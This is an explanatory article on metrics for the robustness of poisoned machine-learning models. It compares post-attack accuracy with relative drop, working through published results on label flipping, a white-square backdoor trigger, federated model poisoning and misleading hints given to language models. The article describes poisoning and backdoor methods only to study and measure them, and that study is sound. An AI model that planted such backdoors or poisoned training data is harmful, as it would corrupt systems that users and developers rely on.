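# Relative drop in accuracy and absolute accuracy as robustness measures for poisoned models

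## Poisoned models and the accuracies measured on them

A poisoned model is a machine-learning model whose training data an attacker has altered. To assess how well a model withstands such an attack, researchers usually measure its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right, and report the result in one of two ways. Absolute accuracy is the model's accuracy after the attack. The relative drop is the share of its original accuracy that it lost. The same two measurements, accuracy before and after the attack, provide both figures, and a reader given only one figure can easily misjudge the model.

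### Data poisoning and its three kinds

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, so anyone who can change some of those examples can change what the model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying existing ones. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), altered samples can enter when developers get data from open datasets, web scraping or outside vendors, and the volume of data makes checking every sample impractical.

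Label flipping is a simple form of poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels of training samples. With two classes, such as spam and legitimate messages, each flipped label becomes the other class; with more than two, a random wrong label replaces the right one. The model learns the false associations along with the true ones, and the boundary it draws between the classes shifts. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but NIST notes that general damage may require a large percentage of poisoned samples.

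Poisoning attacks differ mainly in the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to lower accuracy on test inputs in general, at worst to chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing. An early attack of this kind, from 2008, trained a spam filter on emails labeled as spam but filled with words from ordinary mail, which made the filter block ordinary mail. Careful design makes such attacks far more efficient than randomly flipping labels. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) computed where to place their poisoned examples. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%, even though the defender discarded training examples that looked anomalous.

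Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs. An attacker might want a malware detector to label one malicious program as safe but otherwise work as usual, so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoning and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the attacker might stamp a small white square on some training images and label them all "0". The trained model classifies ordinary digits normally but classifies almost any image with the square as a zero. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works with the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

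Accuracy on ordinary test data mainly measures the effect of indiscriminate poisoning. NIST says that such attacks degrade standard performance metrics, including accuracy, so much that they are usually detectable from those metrics. A targeted or backdoor attack may hardly change those metrics.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation compares two models that ideally differ only in whether an attacker altered the training data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a small comparison of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing pictures. They trained three standard classifiers on the unaltered training images and recorded each one's accuracy on the test images. They then picked 5%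 of the training images at random, 400 of the 8,000, and gave each a random wrong label. They retrained each classifier on the altered data, tested it on the same test images, and repeated the process at 10% and 20%.

The test set has to stay clean. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong too, a model that classified every image correctly would score only 80%, and a model that had learned the attacker's false labels might get credit for them. Accuracy on the training data is no substitute. Zhao and colleagues recount an experiment in which neural networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on test data. (An untouched test set need not be a secret one. Koh and colleagues let their attacker see the test set in advance, since they wanted to know how bad things could get, but the attacker could add points only to the training data.)

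Testing at several poisoning rates matters because two models that lose similar amounts of accuracy under a mild attack can differ more under a heavier one. In the MNIST experiment, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, started at 90.05% and fell to 87.65% at 5% poisoning, 85.90% at 10% and 83.00% at 20%. The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, started at 94.75% and still scored 94.00% with 20% of its training labels wrong. Logistic regression lost 1.85 points more than the forest at 5% poisoning and 6.3 points more at 20%.

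The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it as the number of poisoned training examples divided by the total number of training examples. Koh and colleagues instead divide by the number of clean examples, so their 3% means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, or 2.9% of the total. The difference is negligible at that rate, but a stated rate of 50% would mean half of the training set under the first definition and a third under the second.

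In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *BRFID* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions this way, gives the poisoning rate as a share of one party's labels. When that party flipped 60% of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The shared model's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, because 200 decision trees from honest parties outvoted the attacker's 100. The effect of "60% poisoning" therefore depended on which model was tested.

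### Four quantities and a worked example

The two tests yield two accuracies, and two measures of loss follow from them by arithmetic:

- **Clean accuracy (C)** is the accuracy, on the untouched test set, of a model trained on unpoisoned data.
- **Post-attack accuracy (P)**, also called absolute accuracy, is the accuracy on the same test set after training on poisoned data.
- **Drop in points (D)** is the difference between them, in percentage points: $D = C - P$.
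- **Relative drop (R)** is the share of clean accuracy lost: $R = (C - P)/C$, or simply $D/C$.

In an invented example, model X has a clean accuracy of 95%, which falls to 70% after poisoning. This is a drop of 25 points, and the relative drop is 25/95, or 26.3%. Model Y, also invented, has a clean accuracy of 88%, which falls to 80% after poisoning. This is a drop of 8 points, and the relative drop is 8/88, or 9.1%.

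Model X classified 950 of 1,000 test images correctly before the attack and 700 after it. The drop in points is the 250 lost images divided by all 1,000, or 25 percentage points. The relative drop is the same 250 divided by the 950 that the model used to get right, or about 26%. The 250 is a net figure, since a poisoned model may also correctly classify a few images that the clean one got wrong.

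The same calculation applies to published results, including those reported as error (100% minus accuracy). The last column below is calculated by division from the published accuracies or errors.

| Model and attack | C | P | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (invented) | 95% | 70% | 25 | 26.3% |
| Model Y (invented) | 88% | 80% | 8 | 9.1% |
| Logistic regression on MNIST, 20% of labels flipped (Khan and Abusaqer) | 90.05% | 83.00% | 7.05 | 7.8% |
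| Random forest on MNIST, 20% of labels flipped (Khan and Abusaqer) | 94.75% | 94.00% | 0.75 | 0.8% |
| Spam classifier, 3% poisoned data added (Koh and colleagues) | 97% | 76% | 21 | about 22% |

Evaluations give both P and R because P measures how often the poisoned model is still right, while R measures its sensitivity to the attack as the fraction of its earlier accuracy that it lost.

### Names that hide which number is meant

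Papers on poisoning use terms inconsistently, and "clean" is a major source of confusion because it can describe either the training data or the test data. In the review by Fendley and colleagues, "clean accuracy" means the accuracy of the *poisoned* model on clean test data, which is P. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on finding tampered labels, likewise uses "clean test accuracy" for the attacked model's score on the untouched test set. Without the definition, a reader therefore cannot tell whether a "clean accuracy of 95%" was measured on model X before its attack or on some other model after one.

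The term "poisoned accuracy" can also mislead. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it for the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model still labels correctly. This is not P, because it is measured on a different test set. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses "clean accuracy drop" for the clean model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's accuracy on benign samples, which is D in the list above.

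The percent sign can confuse even a reader who has sorted out the names. A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, while a percent change is a share of the starting value. *Percentages and percentage points*, style guidance from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), illustrates this with 10%, which becomes 9% when it falls by 1 percentage point but 9.9% when it falls by 1%. For model X, "accuracy fell by 25%" should mean that a quarter of the original 95% is gone, which would leave 71.25%, but a writer who had subtracted 70 from 95 could easily write the same sentence.

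In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) poisoned an image classifier's training data by flipping labels and swapping images between the cat and dog classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 65.1%, which is an absolute drop of 27.2 percentage points and a relative drop of 29.5% (27.2/92.3). The text correctly gives the drop as 27.2 percentage points in one place, but elsewhere it says that accuracy "dropped by 27.2%", and the results table lists the change as "-27.2%". Both of these wordings are wrong. A reader who took the table's figure for a relative drop would calculate a post-attack accuracy of 67.2%, about two points too high.

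The same table also lists a fraud detector whose accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. The printed change is "-22.7%", again a drop in points, and the relative drop is 23.4%. The two figures are closer here because the model started closer to 100%. Since R is D divided by C, they are equal only when clean accuracy is 100%. The mix-up would therefore have made little difference in *BRFID*, which correctly reports a "15.63 percentage point drop" from 99.96%, where the relative drop is 15.64%. It matters more for a weak model. One that starts at 50% accuracy and "loses 25%" ends at 25% if the loss is in points, or at 37.5% if it is relative.

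A drop in accuracy written as a decimal can still be ambiguous. Khan and Abusaqer list an "Acc. Drop" of 0.0705 for logistic regression at the highest poisoning rate. This is the difference 0.9005 − 0.8300, or 7.05 points, though it could be mistaken for a fraction of the original accuracy. Readers can check because the paper also gives the clean and post-attack accuracies. Kure and colleagues say in their abstract that poisoning reduced accuracy "by up to 27%" but don't give the accuracy before or after the attack, so that sentence alone isn't enough to work out either P or R.

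## Post-attack accuracy: what the model can still do

Post-attack accuracy, P, is the share of correct answers users can expect after poisoning. A user who submits an input after the attack has a 70% chance of a correct answer from model X, compared with 80% from model Y. These estimates hold only if the test examples resemble users' inputs and the attack used in the evaluation resembles the actual attack.

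A minimum acceptable accuracy after an attack is a minimum for P. Suppose a bank will use a classifier only if it is right at least 75% of the time, even after poisoning. Model Y passes and model X fails. A limit on the relative drop can't replace this requirement. Model Y's relative drop of 9.1% leaves it at 80%, but the same relative drop would leave a model that started at 50% at about 45%. A limit on the drop in points has the same problem, since losing 8 points would leave that model at 42%. Either limit guarantees a level of accuracy only if the bank also knows C, and then the bank is calculating P, because $P = C - D = C(1 - R)$.

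P is also easier to measure. An operator with trustworthy test examples can measure it on a model already in service, whereas D and R also require the accuracy of a model trained on clean data, which a victim of poisoning may never have had. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service whose model would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% with one. The provider would assume that this was the best achievable accuracy. It could still check whether its model met a minimum accuracy, but it couldn't work out how much accuracy the attack had removed.

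P is an average, so it doesn't show which classes the errors fall in. In one experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a label-flipping attack caused an image classifier to label circles as donuts. P was 87.92% on the clean evaluation set, 9.70 points below the accuracy of the unattacked control. Circles made up a tenth of that set, and the model labeled 97.8% of them as donuts, which explains almost the whole loss. Its performance on the other nine classes was near normal.

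### Allowing for the chance of an attack

An organisation choosing between two models rarely knows whether anyone will poison the training data. Let q be the probability that it happens. The model then has accuracy P with probability q and accuracy C otherwise, so its expected accuracy is

$$(1 - q)C + qP.$$

If q is the probability of poisoning, model X's average accuracy is 95 − 25q percent and model Y's is 88 − 8q percent. X has the higher average when 95 − 25q > 88 − 8q, which simplifies to q < 7/17, or about 0.41. X is therefore the better choice unless an attack is fairly likely, even though it loses more than a quarter of its accuracy when attacked. With a 10% chance of poisoning, X averages 92.5% and Y averages 87.2%. With a 60% chance, X averages 80% and Y averages 83.2%.

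X leads by 7 points without an attack and trails by 10 points with one, so the break-even point is q = 7/(7 + 10) = 7/17. If one model leads in both cases, q doesn't change which model is better.

This choice depends on C and P, and the relative drop R adds no information beyond them. The expected accuracy can be rewritten as $C(1 - qR)$, but this formula still requires C and gives the same result. A buyer who knew only that the relative drops were 26.3% and 9.1% couldn't tell which model to choose at any q between 0 and 1.

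The formula makes the strong assumptions that every wrong answer is equally harmful, that the attack has only one possible strength, and that both models are equally likely to be attacked. If there are several possible strengths, the sum has one term for each, weighted by its probability. Expected accuracy can also hide the risk of falling below a required minimum. At q = 0.1, model X has the higher expected accuracy, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its accuracy drops to 70%, below the bank's 75% minimum.

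### Before and after label flipping

Khan and Abusaqer measured C and P for three classifiers on two datasets. They tested logistic regression, the random forest, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The table gives accuracy on the untouched test images at each poisoning rate. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies at 0% and 20% poisoning.

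| Dataset and model | C | P at 5% | P at 10% | P at 20% | D at 20% (points) | R at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% | 7.05 | 7.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% | 4.95 | 5.9% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% | 0.75 | 0.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% | 5.00 | 6.0% |
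| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% | 6.00 | 7.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% | 0.20 | 0.2% |

Logistic regression on MNIST and the SVM on Fashion-MNIST both lost 7.8% of their clean accuracy at the highest poisoning rate, but logistic regression still classified 83% of images correctly and the SVM 71%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show which model is better. They do show that a user who knows only R can't tell how accurate a poisoned model still is.

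The random forest is the obvious choice here, since it has the highest accuracy in every column for both datasets. Its apparent recovery on Fashion-MNIST as the poisoning increases, from 83.85% to 84.35%, is probably noise, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and the difference is only ten of 2,000 test images.

They also tested a backdoor, with a white square as the trigger and class 0 as the target, at the same three poisoning rates. The attack success rate ranged from 96.67% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images changed by at most 1.15 points. The largest loss on either dataset was 3.30 points, or 4.3% of clean accuracy, for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST at 20% poisoning. With 5% poisoning, the random forest scored 94.80% on ordinary MNIST images, classifying one more image correctly than it did without poisoning, and it put every image with the square into class 0. P was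 a fair measure of that model's performance on ordinary inputs, but it did not measure how the model handled inputs with the trigger.

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues at Birmingham City University ran a broader label-flipping study in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*. They trained six algorithms (SVM, decision tree, random forest, k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and perceptron) on four two-class security datasets and flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels. Their results are harder to use because they report each "decrease" in accuracy with a percent sign and never say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

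One of those figures can be checked. They report that the accuracy of k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples, "decreases by 15.48%" on the BotDroid dataset with 25% poisoning. Their own table of accuracies for this algorithm doesn't support either reading:

| Neighbours (k) | C | P at 25% | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.54% | 69.28% | 28.26 | 29.0% |
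| 5 | 96.80% | 70.76% | 26.04 | 26.9% |
| 10 | 96.92% | 87.22% | 9.70 | 10.0% |
| 15 | 96.68% | 88.69% | 7.99 | 8.3% |

None of these equals 15.48. The figure may be the loss between 20% and 25% poisoning, since Paracha and colleagues describe another decrease over that interval, but the table has no accuracies at 20% to check this against. The same doubt applies to the study's other headline figures, such as the decreases of 15.04% for the decision tree and 8.5% for the random forest, both with 15% poisoning on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The accuracies in the table are usable regardless of what the study meant by "decrease".

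Both studies rate the random forest as the most resilient model, but it lost at most 0.75 points in Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping tests, against 8.5 (the unit is unclear) on UNSW-NB15. One likely reason is the number of classes. With ten classes, random wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so the right label easily wins a vote, whereas every flipped label in a two-class task counts toward the same wrong answer. A forest's P on handwritten digits is therefore a poor guide to its P on network traffic.

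### Attack impact in federated learning

Research on federated learning usually reports the drop in percentage points as "attack impact". In each training round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on private data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into the next version. An attacker who controls some clients can poison their data or tamper with their updates directly. Researchers call the second method model poisoning. Much of this literature concerns model poisoning, so its findings may not carry over to poisoned data, though the drop is calculated the same way.

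The shared model's accuracy changes from round to round, so C and P depend on which rounds are used. Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the highest accuracy in any round without an attack minus the highest accuracy in any round with one. This is D, with C and P each taken from the model's best round. They often write it with a percent sign, as in attacks that reduce accuracy "by just 2% and 5%", but they define it as a difference, not a relative drop.

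One paper tested how much damage an attacker could do with a realistic number of clients. When 0.1% of clients held poisoned data and the server simply averaged the updates, accuracy on FEMNIST (handwritten characters) fell from 83.4% to 81.4%, a drop of 2.0 points, or 2.4% of the original accuracy. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR10 (small photographs), a relative drop of 1.7%, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase (shopping records), a relative drop of 0.1%. Model poisoning by only 0.01% of clients did more harm, reducing FEMNIST accuracy to 73.4%. A later passage in the paper is inconsistent with these FEMNIST results. It gives a starting accuracy of 82.3% and losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which would make data poisoning the more harmful attack.

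Later papers mostly keep the subtraction but don't all use the same rounds. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also takes the highest accuracy, and its tables list that accuracy under attack next to the impact, so a reader can recover C by adding the two. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) averages the accuracy over the last 10% of rounds before subtracting. This average is closer to what users would get from a model deployed at the end of training, because the highest accuracy may come from an early round, before the model deteriorated. Timing made a difference in one backdoor test in *Federated Art Chase*, where accuracy dipped by 1.8 points during training but finished within 0.8 points of the control.

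The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of round. Without any attack, *BRFID* gives an accuracy of 99.92% when each client uses its own test set, and 99.96% for the shared model on a common test set. This 0.04-point gap is twice the largest change that label flipping caused in the shared model's accuracy.

Papers also define attack impact in different ways. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) defines it as the drop divided by the accuracy without an attack, which is R. It reports 81.08% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST without an attack and an attack impact of 50.77%, so the attacked model was right about 39.9% of the time. A reader using the older definition would subtract and get 30.3%. The same paper tested a defence that reduced the impact slightly, to 50.01%, but also lowered the starting accuracy to 79.01%. P with the defence is about 39.5%, so users would have gained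 nothing from it.

*SoK* (2025), a benchmark covering 2,040 combinations of attacks, defences and training conditions, mostly reports plain accuracy under attack. For data-poisoning attacks, it adds a score equal to P/C plus the attack success rate. P/C is the share of clean accuracy that the model kept, or 1 − R, so an attack scores highest when it succeeds often without reducing ordinary accuracy.

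Readers also learn little about a defence or a training method from a drop in points unless they know the task. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), attackers controlled 30% of the clients and poisoned all of those clients' data. The loss of accuracy was 41.83 for detecting spam text messages and 3.25 for detecting Android malware.

### A good start or good resistance

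The main weakness of P is that it mixes resistance to the attack with the model's accuracy before the attack. In Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping results, P ranks random forest first, logistic regression second and SVM third at every poisoning rate on both datasets, which is also their order before any poisoning. This ranking gives no information about resistance that the clean accuracies didn't already suggest, and it hides the fact that the SVM lost less accuracy than logistic regression on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM trained on clean data (76.65%) scored below logistic regression trained with a fifth of its labels wrong (77.95%).

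Similar values of P can also follow very different losses of accuracy. In the Birmingham study, k-nearest neighbours with k = 15 fell from 80.71% to 74.62% on UNSW-NB15 after 25% poisoning, a loss of 6 points. With k = 3, it fell from 99.61% to 73.49% on CIC-IDS-2017 at the same poisoning rate, a loss of 26 points. Researchers studying what makes a model resistant need to distinguish these cases by adjusting for clean accuracy in some way.

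A designer can sometimes trade one measure for the other, as nearest-neighbour classifiers show. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) works out exactly how many training examples an attacker must replace to change one prediction. Each replacement can move a vote from the right label to a rival, which closes the gap by two, so the attacker needs half the right label's lead over the runner-up, rounded up. With five neighbours and a vote of four to one, the lead is three and two replacements are enough. Using more neighbours allows larger leads, which take more replacements to overturn.

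On MNIST, with 60,000 training images, Gao and colleagues found that classifiers with a large k kept about 80% accuracy when the attacker could replace 100 examples. By their formula, an image stays correctly classified under that attack only if the right label leads by more than 200 votes, so k has to exceed 200. The large k slightly lowered accuracy without an attack. Neural networks were more accurate without an attack but more vulnerable in a related test where the attacker added examples. The 80% figure differs from P, which comes from a single poisoned model tested on every image, because the attacker knew each test image in advance and altered the training set separately for each one. That makes the attack much harsher than its 100 examples, 0.17% of the training set, would suggest.

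The Birmingham accuracies show the same tradeoff for ordinary label flipping and a single poisoned model. On all four datasets, k = 15 was slightly less accurate than k = 3 on clean data but much more accurate when 25% of labels were flipped. The expected-accuracy formula gives how likely such an attack must be for k = 15 to be the better choice.

| Dataset | k = 3: C → P | k = 15: C → P | k = 15 is better if q exceeds |
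|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.54% → 69.28% | 96.68% → 88.69% | 4.2% |
| CTU-13 | 97.80% → 72.00% | 96.55% → 87.52% | 7.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.57% → 64.48% | 80.71% → 74.62% | 7.8% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.61% → 73.49% | 99.42% → 90.43% | 1.1% |

Setting k = 15 lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less and raises accuracy after the attack by 10 to 19 points. It is the better choice on each of these datasets if poisoning on this scale has even a one-in-ten chance of happening.

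## Relative drop: how much of its clean accuracy the model lost

The relative drop, R, adjusts for a model's starting point by dividing the points it lost by its clean accuracy. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) justify the division with two models that each lose 5 points. The model that falls from 80% to 75% loses 6.25% of its clean accuracy, while the one that falls from 60% to 55% loses 8.33% because it started lower.

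Dividing by clean accuracy also puts strong and weak models on a common scale, because no model can lose more points than it has. A model that falls from 30% to 0% loses 30 points, while one that falls from 95% to 60% loses 35. Ranking by points lost would rank the first model as more robust, but its R is 100%, compared with 36.8% for the second.

Samsami and colleagues tested whether larger language models are better at resisting false hints. They gave eight open-weight models multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks and added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one. The benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a drop in points on one is hard to compare with a drop on another, so they divided each drop by the model's clean accuracy. In all four model families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy. Smaller models also tended to lose more points, so this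 finding doesn't depend on the division. The study altered prompts, not training data, so the same calculation can be used for poisoned models, but the findings may not apply to them.

In another of their experiments, a high R was a good result. They told the models to pick a wrong answer on purpose, and the models that followed the instruction best lost the most accuracy. R measures how far accuracy fell, and whether that reflects robustness depends on the design of the test.

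### The Performance Drop Rate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, introduced the same ratio under the name Performance Drop Rate (PDR). Their benchmark, whose original name was PromptBench, tests language models on instructions with typos, swapped synonyms, irrelevant sentences or clumsy translations. They define the rate as

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{total score with the altered prompt}}{\text{total score with the original prompt}}.$$

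For a classification task, both totals count right answers on the same test items, so the fraction is P/C and the PDR equals R.

The benchmark divides by the clean score because its 13 datasets are not all scored by accuracy. Reading comprehension uses F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer, and translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Five points of BLEU and five points of accuracy are different quantities, but the share of a score that a model lost has no unit. Still, losing a tenth of a BLEU score isn't necessarily as bad as losing a tenth of the right answers.

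One earlier use of the ratio is closer to poisoning. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017) describes the Relative Loss of Accuracy, which compares a classifier trained on noisy data with the same kind of classifier trained without the noise. Like a poisoning attack, the noise alters the training data, but no attacker chooses where it goes.

Researchers still use the ratio, though not uniformly. Kumar and Mishra's (2025) survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no unified metrics for robustness. It lists "accuracy drop" as one measure and describes it as a decrease on challenging data compared with clean data, but doesn't specify whether to divide that decrease by the clean accuracy.

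*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the PDR to test a defence against reworded inputs. It also reports the accuracy before and after each attack, which the ratio alone doesn't show. On a set of movie reviews, an undefended model lost 81.73% of its accuracy on average over three attacks, and the defended model lost 58.35%. The defence lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 92.09% to 90.88%. Under the harshest attack, the defended model was right on only 30.37% of reviews, which is worse than guessing between positive and negative.

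### Net loss and answers lost

R is a net figure. Suppose the test set has n items. The attack turns b right answers into wrong ones, and c answers that used to be wrong become right. The clean model had nC right answers, so

$$R = \frac{b - c}{nC}, \qquad \text{share of solved items lost} = \frac{b}{nC}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, a model has a clean accuracy C of 92%. After poisoning, it gets 5 of the 92 items it had solved wrong and 3 of the other 8 right. Its poisoned accuracy P is 90%, and its relative drop R is 2/92, or 2.2%. The share of solved items it lost is 5/92, or 5.4%, about two and a half times R. An evaluator can't calculate this share from C and P alone, because losing 2 items and gaining none would give the same two accuracies. The calculation requires a record of which items the model got right before and after poisoning.

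The two figures are equal when the model gains no correct predictions. Wang and colleagues report an attack that cut the undefended model's accuracy on movie reviews from 92.09% to 6.32%. R is therefore 93.14%, the same as the attack success rate they list. The two match because attacks of this kind start from inputs that the model classifies correctly and reword them until it fails, so c is zero. Poisoning is different, because retraining on altered data can change any prediction in either direction.

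Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *XYEval*. They added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to the tasks in six existing benchmarks and measured how much five models' scores fell. This too is an attack on inputs. They give the relative change over the whole benchmark and over only the tasks the model had solved without the suggestion. The table shows some of their results, with the signs reversed so that a positive number is a loss.

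| Model and benchmark | Original score | Score with bad advice | R | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Humanity's Last Exam | 45.5% | 41.6% | 8.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT 5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 45.4% | 38.2% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 51.8% | 48.5% | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | 90.0% | 75.5% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
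| Gemini 3.7 Flash, SWE-bench Pro | 61.5% | 63.0% | −2.4% | 6.5% |

In the last row, R is negative because the model did better with the bad advice. Of the 200 programming tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Pro, it solved 123 without the advice and 126 with it. With the advice, it failed 6.5% of those 123, or 8 tasks, so it must have solved 11 that it had failed without the advice. R measures only the net change, so anyone who saw only R would conclude that the advice did no harm.

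The gap between the two figures tends to be wide when the original score is low, because the model has more wrong answers that could become right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, more than half of Claude Opus 4.8's original answers were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 90% of the tasks, the two figures nearly agree. The choice of figure also affects rankings. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-smallest loss of the five models by R but the second-largest by the share of solved tasks lost.

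Since c can't be negative, the share of solved items lost can never be smaller than R. Two pairs of results in *XYEval* seem to break this rule, both on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. R is 26.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the shares of solved items lost are 22.7% and 25.2%. This is probably because the benchmark score gives equal weight to three domains, although one has 50 tasks and the other two have 114 each. If every task counts equally, R is 20.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which went from 255 solved tasks to 203, and 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 250 to 197, so the rule holds for both.

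The solved-only figure can include failures due to chance as well as those caused by the bad advice. Wu and colleagues argue that it isolates the effect of the advice, since a model that had already failed a task can't have failed it because of the advice. But they ran the models at temperature 1.0, a setting where the same question can get a different answer each time. A model with an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks would solve about 50 on the first run. On a second run, with nothing changed, it would fail about 25 of those 50 and solve about 25 of the others. R would be close to zero, as it should be, but the solved-only loss would be 50%. The true share of solved tasks that the advice spoiled probably lies somewhere between R and the solved-only figure.

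The same thing happens with poisoned models when training involves chance. Two networks trained on the same clean data but from different random starting points will disagree on some test items, so b is above zero even without an attack. An evaluator using b should train a second clean model and count the items that the first clean model gets right and the second gets wrong. Only the excess over that count is evidence of damage from the poison.

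A study of actual poisoning shows another use for separating the items that a clean model gets right. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added 3% poisoned examples to the training data of linear classifiers and found that some datasets were far easier to poison than others. One property it considered as an explanation was separability, which is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured along the direction the clean model uses to tell them apart, divided by the spread within each class. The study calculated separability once on all the clean test points and once on only those that the clean model classified correctly.

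Measuring separability only on the points that the clean model classified correctly made little difference for most datasets. The exception was Adult, a set of census records on which the clean SVM had an error of 21.5%. Across all test points, Adult's separability was 1.45, close to the 1.15 of Enron, a set of emails. But poisoning raised the error by only 3.2 points on Adult, compared with 31.9 on Enron. On the correctly classified points alone, Adult's separability was 9.65, the highest of any dataset, which fits the small rise much better. Points that the clean model already misclassifies count toward the poisoned model's error, but poisoning didn't cause those errors. Suya and colleagues restricted only separability to the correctly classified points. The increase in error covers the whole test set in both of their tables, so it is a net figure, in which points the poisoned model newly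 gets right offset some of those it newly gets wrong.

### Gains, zeros and models that learn nothing

R is larger in magnitude for a gain than for the reverse loss, because a model can lose at most 100% of its starting score but can gain many times a low one. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 87.5%, while the reverse rise has a PDR of −700%.

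Zhu and colleagues took altered prompts that had worked against the model T5 and tried them on Vicuna. For one type of attack, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, the attack improved Vicuna's scores by 139% on average. A few large gains from very low starting scores could produce this average even if most of the other results were losses, which is one reason to be careful when averaging ratios.

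R is also undefined when C is zero, because calculating it means dividing by C. Someone is unlikely to poison a model that gets nothing right on a whole test set, but zeros are common in smaller units, such as a rare class or a single question. Ackerman and colleagues scored models question by question, comparing the answer to each original question with the answers to reworded versions. Every question that the model first got wrong therefore has a starting score of zero. They note that earlier work left out the undefined cases, which can bias the average. With right-or-wrong scoring, leaving them out can only raise the average drop, because it removes all the gains and leaves the share of originally right answers that were lost. In the example with 92 right answers, calculating the PDR question by question in this way gives 5.4%, while calculating it from the totals gives 2.2%.

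As a replacement, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. In the notation used here, and divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, it is

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{2\arcsin\sqrt{P} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{C}}{\pi}.$$

A negative value means the model lost accuracy. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.5, so the asymmetry is gone. The formula also works when C is zero.

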